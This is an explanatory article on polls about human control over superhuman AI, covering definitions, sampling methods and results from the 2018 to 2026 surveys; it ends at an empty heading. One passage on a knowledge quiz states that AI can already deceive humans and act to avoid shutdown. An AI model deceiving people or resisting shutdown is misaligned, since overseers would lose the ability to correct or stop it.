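# Polling on whether humans should keep final control over superhuman AI

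## What "final control" means and how polls ask about it

Since 2023, pollsters have asked the public what role humans should keep once AI becomes more capable than they are. The questions cover whether such AI should exist, whether companies should first have to prove it safe, whether it may act without asking anyone, and how quickly it should arrive. A person can hold one of these views without the others, but people often quote the answers together as if they all measured support for "human control".

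Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pollsters word the definition differently. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the US poll published with the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, described systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples it gave respondents included designing better AI systems and planning well enough to outmanoeuvre human organisations. The last example bears directly on control, because a respondent who takes it at face value is picturing a system that could get round the people who supervise it.

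Final control is the lasting power of humans to decide, overrule or shut down, whatever the AI advises or prefers. Suppose a country hands its power grid to an AI, which decides which plants run and, in a shortage, which districts lose power, and does this better than any engineer. People have final control if the grid authority can reverse any of those decisions or replace the AI with another way of running the grid, and will still be able to in thirty years. An authority that follows the AI's advice every day for a decade still has final control, as long as it could stop. It has lost final control if it has a formal right to override the AI but nobody could keep the grid running without it, or if the AI can get around an order to shut down.

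### Approval, regulation and pace

Human approval means a person must agree before an AI system takes a given action or decision. On the grid, a duty engineer might have to confirm each time before the AI cuts off a district. Approval and final control can exist without each other, although approval can look like a stricter form of final control because it applies every time. An engineer who gets forty requests an hour, each based on a forecast she cannot check, will probably confirm them all. If the authority also has no way to withdraw the system, there is approval without final control. There could also be final control without approval, if the AI switches lines thousands of times a second without anyone's consent but the authority has a working off switch.

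Surveys about approval mostly concern present-day AI and single decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey from July and August 2026 in which fewer than one in ten US adults would give an unsupervised AI the "final call" on whom to hire, who gets a loan, a college place or parole, or which patient is treated first. Respondents were saying who should sign off on a loan, not who should be able to retire the system that assesses loans, so "final call" here means something different from "final control".

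Regulation of companies is easier to distinguish from final control, at least in principle. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. A standard could serve final control by requiring a tested procedure for taking the AI off the grid. It could also cover only reliability and data protection, in which case an AI that nobody can overrule might pass. The poll result doesn't show which kind of standard respondents had in mind. Control also doesn't depend on regulation, since engineers could keep control of a grid AI in a country with no AI law.

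AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view in a late September poll. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). So at least 16% or so of adults want AI under human control but do not think it is developing too fast.

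### Four kinds of question

Most of the relevant poll questions fall into four kinds. The table puts each of them to the grid example.

| Kind of question | Put to the grid | What a "yes" commits the respondent to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Should an AI that far outdoes every engineer ever exist? | Allowing someone to build it at some point | When, on what terms, and who has the last word afterwards |
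| Condition | Should it exist only once someone has proved it safe and controllable? | No building before the proof | What counts as proof, who judges it, and whether control has to last |
| Approval | May it cut off a district without a person's agreement? | Letting it act alone in decisions of that sort | Whether people can reverse the decision or remove the AI |
| Pace | Should it come more slowly? | Less speed than now | Where development should end |

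When a poll asks whether superhuman AI should ever exist, a "no" reveals much more about a respondent's view of final control than a "yes" does. A respondent who says it should never exist supports a categorical ban, which settles the long-run arrangement (the lasting division of authority between humans and AI) because there would be no superhuman AI to hold authority. A "yes" could come from someone who would leave the power grid to the AI for good or from someone who wants an engineer to keep control of it forever.

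A "yes" to a ban with conditions is support for a conditional ban, so the exact wording of the conditions matters a lot. The October 2025 statement, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public buy-in. Read strictly, these conditions are necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient. Both someone who wants superhuman AI never to exist and someone who wants it as soon as the scientists agree could therefore sign the statement without contradiction.

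An AI can also be controllable at first without humans keeping final control over it. The grid AI might pass every test on the day it takes over, and the authority might then scrap the manual controls to save money. Most people who ask for a controllable AI presumably want it to stay under control, but that is an inference from their answer.

The approval question has the narrowest scope because the answer depends on the decision at stake. A respondent might let the AI reroute current but still insist that a person agree before it cuts power to a hospital. A "no" also leaves open what the person whose approval is required could do if the AI or its owners ignored a refusal.

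Pace questions are the most common kind, but they reveal the least about the end state respondents want. Someone who would like to hand over the power grid to AI in 2060 and someone who would never hand it over can both answer "slower". Some pollsters also combine pace with a condition. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what US AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose to slow down. The condition on stopping is quite weak, because an evaluation that found the systems unsafe would still meet it.

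### How a poll works

Pollsters estimate what a whole population thinks by interviewing a sample, and the estimate depends heavily on how people got into that sample. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses. AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents came from a standing panel recruited this way. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who join through online ads or websites that offer rewards for taking surveys. The Rutgers researchers used a sample of volunteers, with quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and region.

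Opt-in samples cost less than probability-based panels and tend to be less accurate. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each type, almost 30,000 US adults in all, with 28 official benchmarks on matters such as voting and health. All the samples answered the same questionnaire in 2021. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who make little effort and click "yes" whatever the question. On average, 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Opt-in polls on AI may therefore overstate support for a ban if they count "yes" as support.

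Nearly every pollster then weights the answers. If graduates make up too much of the sample, each graduate counts for a little less and everyone else for a little more, until the sample matches the population on the characteristics the pollster chose. Weighting cannot correct for a difference the pollster did not measure. If volunteers for online surveys are unusually relaxed about AI, for example, adjusting for age and education may not remove the resulting bias.

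The margin of error puts a number on the luck of the draw. For a share $p$ among $n$ people chosen at random, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Pollsters normally set $p$ at 0.5, which gives the widest margin of error. With 2,000 respondents, $0.25/2000$ is 0.000125, its square root is about 0.0112, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.0219, or about 2.2 percentage points. If the pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should land within 2.2 points of the true figure.

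Bryson Gillette reported exactly this margin for its 2,000 respondents. But the formula assumes a plain random sample, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* explains that weighting makes the true margin wider. AP-NORC had slightly more respondents, for whom the formula gives 2.1 points, yet it reported 2.9, the margin the formula would give for only about 1,140 people. Most likely, AP-NORC accounted for weighting and Bryson Gillette did not, so Bryson Gillette's smaller margin does not show that its poll was more precise.

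The margin-of-error formula has no firm basis for opt-in samples, because their respondents are not chosen at random. For these samples, some pollsters report a "credibility interval", which depends on a statistical model. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, warned readers in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) not to mistake it for the margin of error.

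Even a correct margin of error covers only sampling error. People who refuse to take part or who misunderstand the question add more error. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the average total error at closer to twice the reported margin. For AP-NORC's 64%, that would mean a range of roughly 58% to 70%, still a clear majority. Small gaps are less reliable, especially between subgroups, because a group of 160 people has a margin of about 8 points even before doubling.

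The population a poll is meant to represent also matters. Many US political polls cover only registered voters. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025) reports that 73.6% of citizens of voting age were registered in 2024, so a poll of registered voters leaves out more than a quarter of adult citizens and all adult noncitizens. Such a poll can still be a good guide to electoral pressure, but it is a poorer guide to what "the public" wants from an arrangement that would bind everyone.

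Finally, some respondents have no view. AAPOR's best-practice guide (2022) advises pollsters to let people skip difficult questions or answer "don't know", and a question about a kind of AI that nobody has yet encountered is surely difficult. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Excluding the unsure raises "too quickly" to 75% without anyone changing their mind. The three answers to AP-NORC's own question about pace (64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow) add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for undecided respondents.

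### Who asks

Campaign groups commissioned most of the poll questions about superintelligence between 2023 and 2025. Sponsors choose the wording, which can shift the answers. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a round-up of that year's polls, includes several by the AI Policy Institute with the polling firm YouGov, and describes the institute as a "pro-caution advocacy organization". The Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement and the accompanying poll, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), it called its survey the first large public one on such systems, to its knowledge, and encouraged independent researchers to run more.

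Academics also ran many surveys, but mostly asked about things other than final control. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023, 92% of which came from academic publications. Most of the questions were about AI in general, followed by AI in particular fields. The sampling was often poor. Of 112 studies, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustment.

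Established pollsters took up human control in 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in mid-September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls followed within three weeks. These pollsters have less of a stake in the answer than a campaign group does, but their questions are also broader. AP-NORC asked about keeping "AI" under human control, and Quinnipiac about "powerful" or "future" AI systems, so a respondent could have been thinking of a chatbot or of a machine that runs the power grid better than any person.

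## Should AI ever be allowed to surpass human intelligence?

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults whether they supported building machines that could do almost any job better than a typical person. The chapter *High-level machine intelligence* (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019) reports that 31% supported developing such machines, 27% opposed it, 29% chose neither and 12% did not know.

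Respondents read that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist once machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". This is a lower bar than it sounds, because the median human has never kept a company's books, and a machine could beat that person at bookkeeping while still being worse than any trained accountant. Zhang and Dafoe noted that many people would call this human-level AI. Superhuman AI is well beyond that level, so a respondent could welcome human-level AI and still dread superhuman AI.

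Even so, only about 8% strongly supported development, and supporters were a minority in every demographic group. More people expected harm to humanity in the long run (34%) than expected good (a little over a quarter), and 12% thought the outcome could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

The 27% who were opposed in 2018 can't be compared directly with the majorities against superhuman AI in later polls, because many people in 2018 chose a neutral answer. Among the 58% who took a side, 47% were opposed.

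### Two polls at 63%

Two US polls in 2023 each found 63% support for preventing AI that surpasses humans. In one, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online from 2 to 6 September for the AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group that commissioned several of that year's polls. In that survey, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

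PC Gamer's article describes the question in two ways. It gives the result as agreement with "actively" preventing superintelligence, but it quotes the question as "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence". Someone who would prefer superintelligence in 2080 to superintelligence in 2030 wants to delay it without preventing it. The headline makes a stronger claim than either description, that voters want to stop superintelligence from "ever being achieved". The safest reading is that 63% wanted regulation to hold superintelligence back for an unspecified period.

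Earlier polling by the institute suggests that people objected partly to the speed of AI development. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans thought US policy should prevent AI from "quickly" reaching superhuman capabilities, which is 12 and 17 points above the 63%. People who object only to reaching superhuman AI quickly can agree with that wording, as can people who oppose reaching it at all. The two polls had different samples, so the gap is a rough guide at best.

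The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, from September 2023, reports that 64% of voters supported a government organisation to audit AI and 14% opposed it. That is almost the same as the 63% support for preventing superintelligence, a far more drastic step. Voters can consistently want both, but the similar support suggests that many were expressing a general wariness of AI and had not weighed the drawbacks of prevention.

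Voters who wanted superintelligence held back were not simply agreeing to every restriction, however, and were often happy for people to learn about AI and work on it. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed releasing powerful models for anyone to use, while 23% were in favour and 30% took neither view. PC Gamer reports that 55% backed a proposal in Congress to widen access to AI education, research and training, with 24% against.

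By its own account, the institute exists mainly to show that the public's worries about where AI is heading are valid, so it has little reason to ask what voters would lose if superintelligence were never built. YouGov did the interviewing, which gives some protection against a skewed sample but not against one-sided questions.

The other 63% comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people regard animals and digital minds, runs it to track attitudes to AI, especially AI that might have feelings. The institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* lists 1,232 adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in a supplement that summer. Only the supplement included the statement behind the 63%, "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans".

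The AIMS figure also has a different denominator. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, counted everyone who agreed at least "somewhat", as a share of the people who had an opinion. The AI Policy Institute's 63% is a share of all respondents, including those who did not know. If $a$ is the share of everyone who agrees and $u$ the share with no opinion, the AIMS method gives

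$$\frac{a}{1-u}$$

Among respondents with an opinion, the institute's figure is $0.63/0.79$, or about 80%. Conversely, the AIMS figure of 63% would fall to about 50% of all respondents if 21% had no opinion, or to about 57% if only 10% had none. So although both polls report 63%, their results could differ by well over ten points when calculated the same way.

The rest of the AIMS questionnaire may have raised this figure. In the main survey of spring 2023, 62% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, compared with 69% in the supplement a few weeks later. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between samples of this size. Pauketat and colleagues explain that the main survey had a moral framing, while the supplement stressed risks and safety. Support was probably higher in the supplement because people had just been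 thinking about dangers. The statement about smarter-than-human AI appeared among the questions on risk, so its 63% is probably too high, even before allowing for people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

In the supplement, only 27% of respondents trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions, and 23% trusted the makers of large language models to put safety ahead of profit. The rest included people who were not sure. These answers are about what companies can and will do, so they don't show what respondents would want if someone they trusted had solved the problem of control.

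### Existence, legality and companies

The communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a narrower question in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

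In the same poll, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI. These totals do not establish that people oppose superintelligence because they expect to lose control of it. Since 58% and 61% add up to 119%, at least 19% of voters must hold both views, but the overlap could be as high as 58%. If it is near 19%, most opponents have some other reason, such as worry about jobs or dislike of the companies.

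The surveys also differ in what they let people reject.

| Survey | Who answered | Kind of AI | What respondents could reject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI, June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Its development, by anyone | 27% opposed, 31% in favour |
| AIMS supplement, summer 2023 | 1,099 US adults | General AI "smarter than humans" | Its development being legal | 63% of those with an opinion for a ban |
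| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 US voters | Superintelligence | Regulation that would let it arrive | 63% for prevention, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Smarter than humans at nearly everything | Companies building it | 58% opposed |

None of these questions is only about whether superhuman AI should exist. A voter might think superhuman AI could cure most diseases but want an international public laboratory, with no shareholders, to build it. She would tell Bryson Gillette that she opposes companies building it, but she would disagree with the AIMS statement because a ban would stop the laboratory too. The same view would therefore count as opposition in one poll and support in the other.

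Her neighbour thinks the world would be better off without superhuman AI, but he expects that an American ban would just leave China to develop it, so he may not support one. He might support a global ban. The AIMS supplement included a question about a similar measure, a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports 64% support for it, almost the same as for banning the technology with no mention of other countries. Either few people reason like the neighbour, or few do so when answering a survey.

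Distrust of governments also seems to have made little difference to support for bans. AIMS respondents trusted governments less than any other part of the AI pipeline, including companies and engineers, but most still wanted governments to impose bans.

A ban also attracts more support as part of a larger package. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause on AI with a ban on superintelligence. Some of the 68% who backed the bill could have wanted only the pause, so the figure is closer to a measure of how many voters would accept a ban if it came with a pause than of how many support the ban itself.

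### Whether opinion has held steady

From 2023 to 2026, polls found close to 60% of respondents against superhuman AI, with figures of 63%, 63% and 58% in the US and 60% for a ban in a UK poll. Each poll asked a different question, so the similar percentages don't necessarily mean that opinion was stable. If opinion had not changed, one would expect more people to object to companies building superintelligence than to support a complete ban, since someone who wants a public laboratory to build it would object only to companies doing so. But the figure for the question about companies was slightly lower, at 58%. Opposition may have softened since 2023, or the difference may come from the definition, the sample or the answer options.

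The best evidence on how much a sample can matter comes from the next AIMS survey, in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two groups of Americans who answered the same questions at the same time. Of the 1,099 people recruited through the survey's usual panels, 66% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% of the 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in academic studies. Prolific had matched its volunteers to the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

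The choice of panel alone shifted the answer by nine points, almost twice the difference between the AI Policy Institute's 63% and Bryson Gillette's 58%. The Prolific users were more familiar with AI, and 64% had held a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the usual sample. But differences in experience with AI, age, sex, income and politics explained only about 8% of the gap in how cautious the two groups were about developing sentient AI, and factors the researchers had not measured accounted for the rest.

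AIMS has repeated its question on banning sentient AI, so a change in wording can't explain the change in answers. Support for a ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Each step is about as large as chance could produce, but the full eight points are roughly double that, so the rise is probably real. However, the question concerns AI with feelings, and someone might support a ban because they worry that the AI would suffer, not because they want humans to stay in control. The question about smarter-than-human AI was in the 2023 supplement, not this series. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another survey and supplement in 2025, which could provide a second result if that question was repeated.

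Unless attitudes to superhuman AI moved far more than attitudes to sentient AI, changes in the questions must explain most of the much bigger jump from 27% opposed in 2018 to 63% for prevention in 2023. Support for banning sentient AI rose by only four points between late 2021 and spring 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the obvious alternative explanation. By 2023 pollsters were asking about a more powerful kind of AI, and they had dropped the neutral option that 29% of people chose in 2018.

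None of the polls since 2023 found a majority in favour of superhuman AI. Where the AI Policy Institute counted both sides, people who wanted to prevent it outnumbered those who disagreed by about four to one, a margin too large for a nine-point error to reverse. It is less certain that opponents are a majority of all adults, because a similar error could bring their share down from 58% to about half.

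### Would they want the ban in 200 years?

If a woman agreed in 2023 that AI smarter than humans should be banned, we can't tell from her answer whether she would want the same ban in force in 2223. "I support banning" is a statement about policy now, and the question gave her no reason to think about any other century.

A respondent in 2023 was probably picturing a superintelligence that would arrive soon. The AIMS supplement asked people to guess when the first one would appear, and the median answer was five years, excluding those who thought it would never happen. A superintelligence in 2028 would come from companies she had read about, using methods that hardly anyone claimed to understand. Most respondents did not trust an AI's creators to keep it under control. That distrust is a good reason for a ban in 2023, but it need not be one in 2223, when those companies will presumably be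 gone and engineers may have had two centuries to work on control.

The 2018 survey offers some evidence that opposition depends on forecasts of this sort. The outcome people expected from high-level machine intelligence had a correlation of 0.69 with their support for developing it, where 1 would mean that one answer perfectly predicted the other. Expectations therefore accounted, statistically, for about half of the variation in support (0.69 squared is 0.48). If better evidence made people more hopeful, many of them might drop their opposition. But people may also predict disaster because they already dislike the idea of such machines, and reassuring evidence would then do less to change their minds.

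An objection on principle would last much longer. If the woman believes that humans should never create anything that outranks them, no advance in safety will end her support for the ban. The nearest measure of this view is a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), in which 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI. About half the public therefore rejects a principled objection to AI, and the other half includes people with no firm view. But the questions were about AI in general, and people who accept a chatbot might well object to a machine more intelligent than any human.

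One finding from AIMS suggests that people want human authority over AI for reasons beyond fear of harm. Pauketat and colleagues found no clear link between how far respondents agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans" and either how dangerous they thought AI was or how much moral concern they had for it. Some people may want humans to stay in charge simply because they think that is humans' place, and proof that AI is safe would remove their fear without changing that belief. They would not necessarily want a permanent ban on superhuman AI, though, because they might accept one that reliably obeyed.

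In the October 2025 poll, which included a conditional ban as an alternative, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed. That is about half the share that opposed it in the polls with no condition, so perhaps half of the people who favour a ban would want to lift it under the right circumstances. This fraction is only a rough estimate because it compares separate polls with different wordings.

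Someone who is undecided about 2223, or who thinks the choice belongs to the people alive then, can still favour a ban now to keep both options open. People can lift a ban later, but they may be unable to undo superhuman AI once it exists, especially if it resists being switched off. Many voters seem sympathetic to this kind of caution. In another of the AI Policy Institute's questions from 2023, 71% said the potential risks of AI outweighed its benefits and that "we should err on the side of caution", while 29% thought too much caution would make us miss out on those benefits.

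Waiting is harder to justify if superhuman AI would save lives, because people who die of diseases it could have cured can't be brought back later. A voter who gives such deaths enough weight should oppose even a temporary ban. None of the poll questions on prevention, bans or company-built superintelligence mentioned them, so the answers show little about how many supporters of a ban would accept such deaths for ten years, let alone two hundred.

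By 2026 the AI Policy Institute was asking voters about the conditions for building powerful AI. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June, voters of both parties said the most powerful AI systems should be built only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. A voter who wanted a ban in 2023 could also agree with this. If she did, she probably meant the ban to last only until someone could show her that people can shut these systems down.

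## Build it only once it is proven safe and controllable: the October 2025 poll

Until October 2025, pollsters mostly asked people whether they were for or against superhuman AI. That month the Future of Life Institute published a poll with a middle option, which was to develop it only after confirming that humans can control it and make it safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 34% of US adults chose this option, while 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The 64% in the institute's press release is the sum of these two groups.

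Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, reaching some by text message and others through a panel. The firm describes them all as "randomly selected", but those from the panel were drawn from a pool of volunteers. The interviews ended 17 days before the institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, so coverage of the statement cannot have influenced the answers.

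### What respondents read first

Before asking about expert-level AI, Bryson Gillette defined it for respondents as autonomous AI that pursues complex goals independently and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. It gave seven examples, including treating patients as well as a specialist doctor, running a company's strategy for years at a time and writing the software behind critical infrastructure. Respondents also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working to build it.

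The description of superhuman AI was more dramatic, with examples such as solving philosophical problems that people have struggled with for centuries and running global shipping better than any human-led institution. It named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intend to build such AI. It also said that, according to many AI researchers, going from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement.

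Both descriptions ended with a sentence presenting the views of proponents and critics. For expert-level AI, proponents expected "many benefits" and critics warned of "significant risks". For superhuman AI, the benefits were "enormous" and the risks "extreme".

The rest of the text seems less neutral. Naming the companies invites people to judge them, and the Future of Life Institute itself cites an April 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The line about months or weeks makes the matter sound urgent. But few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so they did not simply accept what they read.

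Respondents also rated 25 reasons, 13 for developing one of the two kinds of AI and 12 against. If the questionnaire followed the order of Bryson Gillette's report, they did this before choosing a position. They would then have thought about the subject for longer than most people who answer a poll and, unlike most of the public, would have just read about human extinction. A poll that asked the same question without first presenting these reasons might get a different answer.

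### How the 64% divides

Bryson Gillette sorts respondents into three groups. It calls people "not bought in" if they would never allow development or would allow it only once control and safety are confirmed. It calls them "bought in" if they want development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. It calls everyone else "ambiguous".

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
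|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming control and safety | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| None of these | about 4% | about 4% |

The figures for normal business processes are the total who are bought in (17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI) minus the 5%. The last row is the remainder.

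Slightly more adults support a conditional ban on superhuman AI than a categorical one, but the four-point gap is too small to support a strong conclusion. For expert-level AI, the conditional position is more than twice as popular as the categorical one. Since 30% would categorically ban superhuman AI and only 17% would do the same for expert-level AI, at least 13% of adults would categorically ban the first but not the second. Their objection must have something to do with AI exceeding human ability, or with what they expect to follow from that.

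Most people who resist superhuman AI also resist expert-level AI. Bryson Gillette reports that 18% of those not bought in to superhuman AI are ambiguous about or bought in to expert-level AI. Since 64% of adults are not bought in to superhuman AI, this group is roughly 12% of all adults. But the total share who are ambiguous or bought in is only seven points higher for expert-level AI, so about 4% or 5% of adults must object to expert-level AI but not to superhuman AI. It is hard to think of a good reason for that combination, and some of these people probably answered carelessly.

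In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it is controllable, and 82% agreed, 18 points above the October 2025 figure. Support may have grown in the eight months between the polls, but much of the difference could come from the format, because the June question offered only one position. People who never want superhuman AI can agree with the statement, and so can people whom Bryson Gillette would have classed as ambiguous. Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one is shown, would push the figure up further.

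The same June survey suggests that supporters of an outright ban are still a minority. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most voters favoured measures to make advanced AI safe over either a ban or leaving companies alone.

### Reasons for and against

About two-thirds of respondents rated loss of control as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and about as many rated scientific progress as a good reason to develop it. The table shows the share who called each reason "very good" or "somewhat good". Its last three columns group respondents by their score on a quiz about what AI can already do.

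| Reason | All | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against developing superhuman AI** | | | | |
| AI becomes impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Possible human extinction | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI replaces human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Power concentrates in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| AI improves beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
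| It transforms human society and values | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% |
| **For developing superhuman AI** | | | | |
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Creating abundance | 66% | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Exploring and colonising space | 56% | 58% | 57% | 51% |
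| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | 53% | 54% | 51% |

The three reasons about control describe different situations. An AI that decides which power plants run has replaced human decision-making, but people keep final control if the grid authority can still overrule it. If the AI has improved itself so far that no engineer can intervene, people have lost final control. Respondents rated these two dangers almost identically, at 65% and 64%, so either they object to both about equally or they didn't distinguish between them.

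All six dangers scored within five points of each other, so many people may have been expressing a general view of superhuman AI rather than judging each danger separately. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute singles out "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons, but with gaps of one or two points, the ranking could easily be different in another sample.

People can also agree that a danger is a good reason not to build something without thinking it should decide the matter. Since 67% saw scientific progress as a good reason to go ahead and 66% saw loss of control as a good reason not to, at least 33% of adults must think both. Transformer adds that a majority called extinction and loss of control "very good" reasons, so the concern was strong. Only 23% thought loss of control was a bad reason to hold back.

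Unlike the 2023 questions about bans, this poll mentioned that superhuman AI might cure diseases. 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 22% called it a bad one. Far more people, 83%, thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Some people presumably want a cure for cancer but not an end to death, and the superhuman item combined the two. Others may think that AI as good as today's best doctors would be enough. The poll can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters because people who hold the second view would give up very little by banning superhuman AI.

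Many more people would permanently ban superhuman AI than expert-level AI, and fear alone does not explain the gap. On average, 64.5% of respondents considered each listed danger of superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, compared with 61.8% for expert-level AI. The average share who considered each benefit a good reason for development was 60% for superhuman AI and 68% for expert-level AI, but this comparison is loose because the lists contain different benefits. Competing with other countries appeared on both lists and was rated almost the same, at 59% for superhuman AI and 60% for expert-level AI. The dangers listed for expert-level AI also included systems that improve "without human permission", which is close to the question of human approval, and 59% considered this a good reason not to develop expert-level AI.

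### Do people who know more want more caution?

Opposition to superhuman AI rose with respondents' scores on a quiz about AI's abilities. Bryson Gillette listed 16 abilities, such as recommending films, translating correctly or running a successful company, and asked when AI would have each of them, if ever. Among the 24% of respondents who got at least 12 right, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI. The figure was 64% among the 61% with moderate scores and 49% among the 15% who got seven or fewer right. The low-scoring group had about 300 people, so chance could shift its result by about six points, much less than the 23-point gap between the lowest and highest scorers.

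Bryson Gillette concludes that people who know more about AI's current abilities are more likely to recognise its risks and support regulation. The poll did find this pattern, but the quiz used to measure knowledge also partly measures alarm about AI. Two of the abilities it tested were deceiving humans and taking action to avoid being shut down. AI can already do both, so respondents who believed this scored higher, and those who believe AI already resists being switched off have an obvious reason to oppose a more powerful version. Recalculating the results without those two items would show how much of the pattern depends on them.

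Age may also play a part. Nearly half of the high scorers (47%) were 55 or older, and the people not bought in to superhuman AI were also older than average.

Self-assessed knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Among people bought in to superhuman AI, 36% claim advanced or expert knowledge and 42% use AI tools every day. Among those not bought in, 55% say they have no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding, and 27% have never used an AI tool. So whether "informed" people are more cautious depends on whether the pollster tests their knowledge or asks them to rate it themselves. Some of the conflict is probably due to people overrating their knowledge, but daily users also have experience that the quiz doesn't measure.

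Low scorers were not especially keen on superhuman AI either. 23% supported it, compared with 13% of high scorers, and about 8% took none of the positions, compared with 2%. They were also less likely than high scorers to find the benefits persuasive. Their lower opposition seems to come at least partly from a lack of interest in the subject.

Among the minority who support superhuman AI, two-thirds are men, 39% are under 35, 22% work in tech and 47% are Republicans. Those who resist it are close to the overall population in ideology, but are more likely to be women and to be older.

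### Who should decide, and under what rules

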